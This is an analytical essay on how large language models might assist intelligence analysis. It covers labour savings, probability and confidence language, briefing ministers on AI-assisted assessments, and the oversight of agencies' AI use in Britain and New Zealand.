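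Most of Dover's remedies still work despite this, because they don't rely on the model's account of its own reasoning. However the model reasons, an analyst can trace documents, find independent sources, change the prompt and look for contrary evidence. The log is still partly useful because it contains the model's inputs and outputs, though it can't include steps the model never wrote down.

Removing documents and checking whether the answer changes is probably the best substitute for the transparency that Dover wants. If the answer stays the same without the intercepted call, the model did not need the call, even if it cited the call in its explanation. When two documents have the same content, removing either one alone may not change the answer, so the analyst also has to remove documents in combination. Four documents can be removed in 15 combinations, but forty can be removed in more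 than a trillion, so the analyst has to choose which to try.

### A filter for a million messages

Suppose an agency intercepts 1,000,000 messages and 100 of them matter. A filter catches 95 per cent of the messages that matter and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 10,094 messages, of which 95 matter and 9,999 don't, and misses 5 that matter.

Reading only the messages the model flags cuts the amount of reading by 99 per cent. At a minute per message, ten analysts would need a year to read everything, while one analyst would need about a month to read the flagged messages. But about 99 in every 100 flags are false, and the analyst has to stay alert through all of them.

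The five missed messages are harder to find. They are among the 989,906 that the filter rejected, and an analyst who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding any of the five. A clever adversary would also try to write messages that the filter rejects.

Whether the filter saves labour depends on what the agency did before. If ten people used to read everything, the filter does the work of more than nine of them. More likely, nobody read everything, since Dstl says that getting through all the available data would take millions of analysts. In one month, a single analyst could have read 10,094 messages picked at random and found, on average, one that mattered. With the filter, the same analyst could find up to 95 in the same time. The agency would still employ one analyst, so Dover can consistently predict both an enormous gain in productivity and no saving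 in labour.

### Does AI save analysts labour?

Dover gives no figures for his claim that LLMs will not save labour in the short to medium term, and good figures are hard to get. Dstl tried experiments but often found too few people to test. Nobody knows, either, what would have happened if an analyst had decided differently.

Programmers are easier to study than analysts, and they also have to check what the model produces. In early 2025 the research group METR ran a trial with experienced developers working on code they knew well. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. The tools have improved a great deal since, and METR's later estimates do not reliably establish the current effect. The developers' mistaken belief is perhaps the more useful finding for an agency,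 which shouldn't rely on asking its analysts whether AI saves them time.

A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed more than 100,000 developers. AI raised their coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the paper, projects rose by 50 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that if AI became 10 per cent cheaper relative to people, developers would use only about 2.5 per cent more of it per unit of human effort. In app stores, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

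The parallel with intelligence is fairly close. A model can draft ten assessments in the time an analyst used to need for one, but somebody still has to check the sources, and the minister has no more time to read the assessments than before.

A critic of Dover could use the same study against him. If the same developers release 30 per cent more software, about 23 per cent fewer of them could release the old amount. An agency might be able to produce the same number of assessments with a similar cut in staff, if its work is like software development in this respect and the quality holds up. The gains have also grown with each generation of tools, and Dover's medium term is long enough for several more generations. Coding activity rose by 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous ones.

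The critic could add that software can do much of the checking. It can keep the log, rerun a prompt in fifty variations and test the effect of removing thousands of different combinations of documents overnight. In the filter example, a second model might reread the flagged messages and keep 90 per cent of the important ones and 10 per cent of the others. The analyst would then have about 1,085 messages to read instead of 10,094, but would miss another nine or ten important ones.

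This is a good argument for routine work such as translating and sorting, where Dover is probably already wrong about the labour each item takes. It is weaker for the final judgement, because a checking model may share the first model's mistakes and skilled people still add something. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues compared a frontier LLM with human experts on a data-analysis task in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), and the experts did better on average and varied less. The study tested the model working alone, so it supports keeping an expert involved but doesn't show how many hours the expert needs.

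Dover's prediction is most likely to hold if it refers to the total number of staff. Agencies can spend any hours they save on the messages they now ignore. Whether they do that or cut jobs will depend on their budgets as much as on the models.

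## What should policymakers be told about AI-assisted intelligence?

Ministers usually see only a page or two of conclusions, however carefully an analyst checks a model's work. Dover says very little about ministers in his LLM essay. He wrote more about politicians and intelligence in a 2025 article on Iran, but it never mentions AI, so applying it to AI requires inference.

### The row over Iran

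On 21 June 2025 American aircraft dropped a dozen 30,000-pound bombs on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordo, deep inside a mountain. President Trump declared the target "completely and totally obliterated", as American University's *What Damage Did the US Do to Iran's Nuclear Program?* (2025) recounts. Within days, a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that the strikes had set Iran back by months rather than years, according to the BBC's *Damaged or destroyed*.

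Dover responded in The Conversation with *Row over damage to Iran's nuclear programme raises questions about intelligence*, which quotes former American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld: "if it was a fact it wouldn't be called intelligence". Dover says the dispute arose partly because the evidence is hard to reach and partly because Trump would obviously prefer an official finding that his orders had set Iran's nuclear programme back by years. The finding also mattered for diplomacy, because Iran would bargain from a weaker position without a nuclear programme but could present itself as an emerging nuclear power if the programme had survived. Dover says the secret assessment is meant to help shape what the president, his diplomats and his armed forces do next.

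Dover accepts that a government may reasonably tell the public something different from what it believes in private, but a large gap between the two is dangerous. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American leaders made unequivocal statements about weapons of mass destruction that turned out to be overstated. Later inquiries suggested that the agencies had let political need shape their assessments, or had not warned enough about what they did not know. Dover concludes that using intelligence to justify military action is hazardous because officials leak, and that a government whose published intelligence proves wrong loses trust and some of its freedom to use intelligence at all.

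Some of the Iran estimates conflicted less than the headlines implied because they were about different things. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, called the sites "severely damaged" but thought Iran could enrich uranium again in a "matter of months", while the Pentagon settled on a setback of "one to two years", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. Both could be right if Iran can restart some enrichment long before it rebuilds everything.

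The leaked assessment also carried a "low confidence" label (The National, 2025), which is easy to misread.

### Probability and confidence

Analytic confidence describes how well founded an estimate of probability is, so low confidence does not mean "probably wrong". Suppose a foreign navy has held an exercise in six of the last ten Junes. An analyst can say with high confidence that an exercise next June is likely. If one new agent says the navy will sail on Friday, the analyst might also call that likely, but with low confidence, because the next report could overturn that estimate.

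British analysts choose their probability words from an official scale, the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
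| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Analysts rate confidence separately as high, moderate or low, after considering the information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

The American scale differs slightly. British analysts call an event with a 40 per cent chance a "realistic possibility", while American analysts call it "unlikely". *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees American intelligence (ODNI), also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Senior readers have found that combination confusing, according to the National Intelligence University.

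The British guidance favours words over numbers because a figure such as 55 per cent looks more precise than most intelligence allows. But people use the same phrase for different probabilities (Dhami, 2018). A published scale reduces this inconsistency, at least for readers who remember it.

### Four links in a chain

In Centrum Balticum, Dover argues that analysts should state a measure of confidence in the underlying intelligence, the prompting, the model and its output, because LLMs are at their core making probabilistic assessments. He does not explain how to combine the four measures or whether ministers should see them.

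Suppose an assessment needs all four links to be sound, each is sound 90 per cent of the time, and they fail independently. All four will then be sound about 66 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so at least one will fail about one time in three, even though each looks good by itself.

The links are unlikely to fail independently. A leading prompt tends to produce a bad output, and a poisoned document can distort the model's output. The chain would hold 90 per cent of the time if all four links always failed together, but only 60 per cent if no two ever did. An analyst can't tell from the four separate figures where in that range the answer lies.

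The 90 per cent may also be wrong. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study by Hughes, Carter and colleagues for the Alan Turing Institute, warns that errors can build up when one model works from another's output. It also describes a feedback loop in which a biased model steers collection towards similarly biased data, then gives its own predictions higher confidence scores.

Even if the 66 per cent figure were correct, the probability that the conclusion is true could be higher, because a broken chain can reach a true conclusion by luck. If half the conclusions from broken chains happen to be right, the probability rises to about 83 per cent, which would change "likely" to "highly likely" on the British scale. If an adversary caused the failures, nearly all of those conclusions would be false and the probability would stay close to 66 per cent.

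A minister also can't tell from a single number what could be done about the doubt. One report might score 66 per cent because its only agent is unreliable, and another because software translated a dialect poorly. Waiting a day for a linguist would help only with the second.

Every link can be sound even when the reasoning behind the question is bad. Jones (2026), in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, told a story about KGB officers in London in the early 1980s. They counted the lights left on late at the Ministry of Defence, on the theory that more lights meant Britain was more likely to be planning a strike. They could have counted perfectly and still learned nothing about British intentions. An analyst who asked an LLM to count lit windows in satellite pictures would have the same problem, and none of Dover's four measures clearly covers it.

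### How British officials reacted to AI evidence

The Turing Institute study tested what senior officials want to know before they act on AI evidence. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the British government, commissioned the study. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, then ran an exercise with 16 senior officials. The exercise used a scenario about election security, with invented output from an imaginary classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, as the evidence.

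The officials questioned AI-assisted intelligence much harder than they normally question other intelligence. All of them disliked relying on a model nobody could interpret. They generally trusted AI more to identify an event than to explain its cause. They would use it to start an investigation but not, by itself, to justify high-stakes action. One participant admitted "I know so little about AI" and did not feel able to decide. The people with technical knowledge led the conversation, which left the others out of parts of it.

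The sixteen participants in the CETaS study may have been more cautious than usual because they knew researchers were watching them. The study also used a classifier, which is a different tool from an LLM that writes fluent paragraphs. CETaS, a centre at the Turing Institute, expects officials to ask for less assurance as they get used to AI. That could be a mistake, because a minister can't learn the error rate of a classified system by using a chatbot at home.

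Participants mostly agreed that analysts need only state in a finished assessment that AI played a part, since they remain responsible for weighing its errors. If AI's part was minor, even mentioning it might distract the reader. CETaS proposes that analysts reduce the technical measurements to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help them choose the probability term and write the confidence statement.

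The analyst can follow both this proposal and Dover's, though they seem to conflict, by recording all four of the measures Dover wants and telling the minister about the weakest. British analysts already have to identify the specific source of the remaining uncertainty in their confidence statements and, where appropriate, say how to reduce it. For the regiment in the earlier example, the minister might read: "The regiment has probably left its barracks. Our confidence is low because the judgement depends on a machine translation, which a linguist will check tomorrow." Mentioning the software is useful here because it gives the minister a reason to wait.

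The study made six recommendations:

- official guidance on how to describe AI's limitations and when to disclose its use
- assessments that any reader can follow, with technical detail on request
- a review of analysts' training needs
- basic training for decision-makers and their staff
- short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings
- formal accreditation of AI systems, with each organisation checking whether a system suits a particular problem

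Little has visibly followed. The UK government's guidance on uncertainty and its *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, both published on the same day in 2025, do not mention AI, though officials may have written classified guidance that does. The public standards do address some of the same issues by telling analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment, record their methods and make judgements that evidence could prove false.

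Training looks like the larger gap. Most intelligence analysts receive little instruction in what AI outputs represent or how to evaluate them, according to *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026). Analysts who haven't been taught to look for a model's weaknesses are unlikely to explain them well to a minister.

### Letting policymakers question the archive

Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, has instead suggested a chat interface where policymakers would type questions and a model would search thousands of finished assessments and write an answer with citations. The Strategist's *Artificial intelligence and the future of espionage* (2025) reports that Neuberger sees this as a way to make existing work more accessible, while analysts go on producing new assessments.

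Policymakers could get answers much faster. A minister who learns at midnight that a port has closed could ask what the agencies have said about it since 2019, and read the answer before an analyst had found the files. The model would also use old assessments that nobody now opens. Because it would search only finished work, analysts would already have weighed the sources once.

Analysts do more than fetch documents. An analyst might know that a 2021 assessment relied on an agent whom the service later stopped trusting, or might tell a minister that a port matters less than the railway behind it. A model can also drop qualifications when it merges documents. If one assessment calls an attack likely with low confidence and another calls it unlikely with high confidence, a summary saying that "views differ" would leave out the most useful information in both, the likelihoods and the confidence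 levels.

Letting leaders question a chatbot directly also creates a political risk. Dover's account of Iraq concerns agencies that may have slanted their assessments to suit leaders. With a chatbot, a leader could rephrase a question until the answer was pleasing, without any official slanting an assessment. This worry is realistic because leading questions can sway even very accurate models.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* offers some evidence from outside intelligence. When experts fully embraced modelling tools and showed the forecasts directly to laypeople, the future looked so certain that the laypeople saw no need for expert guidance. Experts who used the forecasts selectively and kept an appropriate amount of uncertainty in view remained useful.

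An agency could reduce these risks by having the system quote each original judgement with its date, probability and confidence, mark the ones that analysts have withdrawn, and send every question to a duty analyst. The record of questions would also help a later inquiry see whether a minister had kept asking until the system gave the answer they wanted. With those precautions, Neuberger's idea seems sensible for looking up what agencies have already concluded, but policymakers should still talk to an analyst before deciding to bomb a target.

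No way of presenting intelligence will help if the leader ignores it. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, written during a ceasefire in the later American and Israeli war with Iran, finds that American intelligence agencies appeared to have little influence on White House decisions.

### Who checks the agencies?

Ministers can ask for a secret briefing, but the public has to rely on whoever oversees the agencies. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, argues that this oversight is weak. The campaign group concludes that agencies probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets, almost entirely in secret. It says British governments exempt the agencies from many of the rules they do make, which leaves the agencies using AI "with few guardrails or consequences".

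Privacy International had to piece this together from leaks, procurement requests and public statements, so its picture of what the agencies do is partly guesswork. Britain does have inspectors, and the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* says they routinely find good practice and staff applying the necessary safeguards, but that finding is about surveillance powers in general. The commissioner's office, IPCO, also published two documents on AI in spring 2025. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its own resourcing and remit, but welcomed the first signs of action.

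Intelligence chiefs have publicly warned of cyber threats without explaining to citizens how Britain's own services check the AI they use. In his Cambridge speech on 20 November 2026, Jones listed "the exponential rise in AI driven offensive cyber-attacks" among the threats facing Britain. The head of MI6 has since told the world to prepare for "broad, complex cyber disruption", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

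New Zealand has shown that a watchdog can publish more than this without exposing operations. Horsley (2026), the inspector-general for both of the country's intelligence agencies, reviewed their use of AI and published *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, a short summary of a classified report. Neither agency had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. Both used it for work such as sorting large amounts of data for people to analyse. Horsley also found that guidance was scattered across the agencies' document systems and that some paperwork described the risks poorly.

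New Zealand's intelligence law does not expressly mention AI. An agency needs a warrant for the intrusion of covertly watching someone in a private place, whether or not software then analyses the recording. A watchdog can therefore learn little from a warrant about which model an agency used or how often it was wrong. Horsley wants the agencies to build procedures for independent oversight into their systems while they are still in the early stages of adopting AI.
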